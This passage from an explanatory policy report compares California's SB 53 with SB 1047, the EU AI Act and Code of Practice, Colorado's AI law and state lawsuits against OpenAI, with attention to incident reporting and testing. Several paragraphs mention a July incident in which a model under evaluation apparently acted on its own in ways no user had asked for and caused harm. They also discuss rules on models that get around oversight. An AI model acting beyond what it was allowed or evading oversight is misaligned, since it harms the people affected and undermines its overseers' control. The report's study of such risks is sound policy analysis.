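The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". One of them narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The legislators had considered a wider definition and dropped it, so inherited blind spots don't explain the harm requirement.

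SB 1047 also defined incidents more widely, to include those that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed this definition would have covered the July incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the wording supports him. Lawyers could still have argued about "demonstrably increased" too.

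A blind spot better explains how the law treats testing. The companies' frameworks present evaluations as a way to discover danger and focus much less on the danger of running them. SB 53 rests on a similar assumption. Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, and the statute's finding (i) connects incident reporting with "post-deployment impacts". In July the evaluation caused the harm, before the more capable model had been released to anyone.

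The incident would be simpler to handle under the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody was injured. Officials would still have to decide whether the breach was serious. They might also face a dispute over whether the AI Act covers the unreleased model, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already in public use. The Code also covers serious harm to health, so a single case could be reportable, whereas California would usually require more than 50 victims.

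### What laws about models do reach

A law about how customers use AI would not have covered the July incident, which involved no customer. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses exempt research and testing before a product reaches the market. SB 53 does require large developers' frameworks to address internal use, models that get around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. Developers must also send summaries of any risk assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. Lawmakers had little reason to think about these subjects until company frameworks and the researchers behind them made them familiar, which is probably the best argument for borrowing from those frameworks.

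The provisions still require little. A company that assesses less has less to summarize, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that depends on an assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. They also criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not expressly allow them to share the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

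The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. Its definition covers foundation models of any size, and theft of weights counts if it damages property. But the chapter uses the definition only to decide which employees have protection, so an employee's job may involve incidents that the company does not have to report.

Outsiders learned most of what they know about the July attack because OpenAI chose to let them investigate. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so they learned much more about the agents than about the company running them. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

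### Laws that start from use

The AI Act has separate rules for systems with high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. If an employer in Germany buys the recruitment tool from the earlier example, the firm that built it must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the tool, monitor it and tell workers about it. A deployer's careless choice can therefore break this law, but not SB 53.

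These duties are taking much longer to come into force than the ones on general-purpose models. They were due in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The rules also depend on lists of uses that legislators wrote in advance. A manager who pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot is using AI for hiring, but the chatbot's maker may never have intended or advertised it for that. A firm that builds a system for a listed use can also decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, and document that decision.

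Colorado passed the best-known American law of this kind in May 2024. As passed, it required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI was a substantial factor in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people that AI was involved and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision, with human review where feasible. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so here a standards body's text did enter the law. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, as under SB 53. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

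Some newer laws regulate one use at a time. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions two that were not yet in effect that October, one on children's safety with companion chatbots and one on toys that contain chatbots. They will cover harms that SB 53 does not, but a legislature has to notice each use before it can regulate it.

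States have meanwhile relied on older law. At least eight are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. These claims don't depend on training computation or on 50 people being hurt at once. But the state must prove its case after the harm has happened, and no court has yet decided whether all of these claims can apply to a chatbot's conversations.

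Complying with laws about uses also requires information that only the model's developer has. A firm that builds a recruitment tool cannot take reasonable care without knowing how the underlying model performs for different groups. California's transparency report would list the model's supported languages and release date, but not its performance for different groups.
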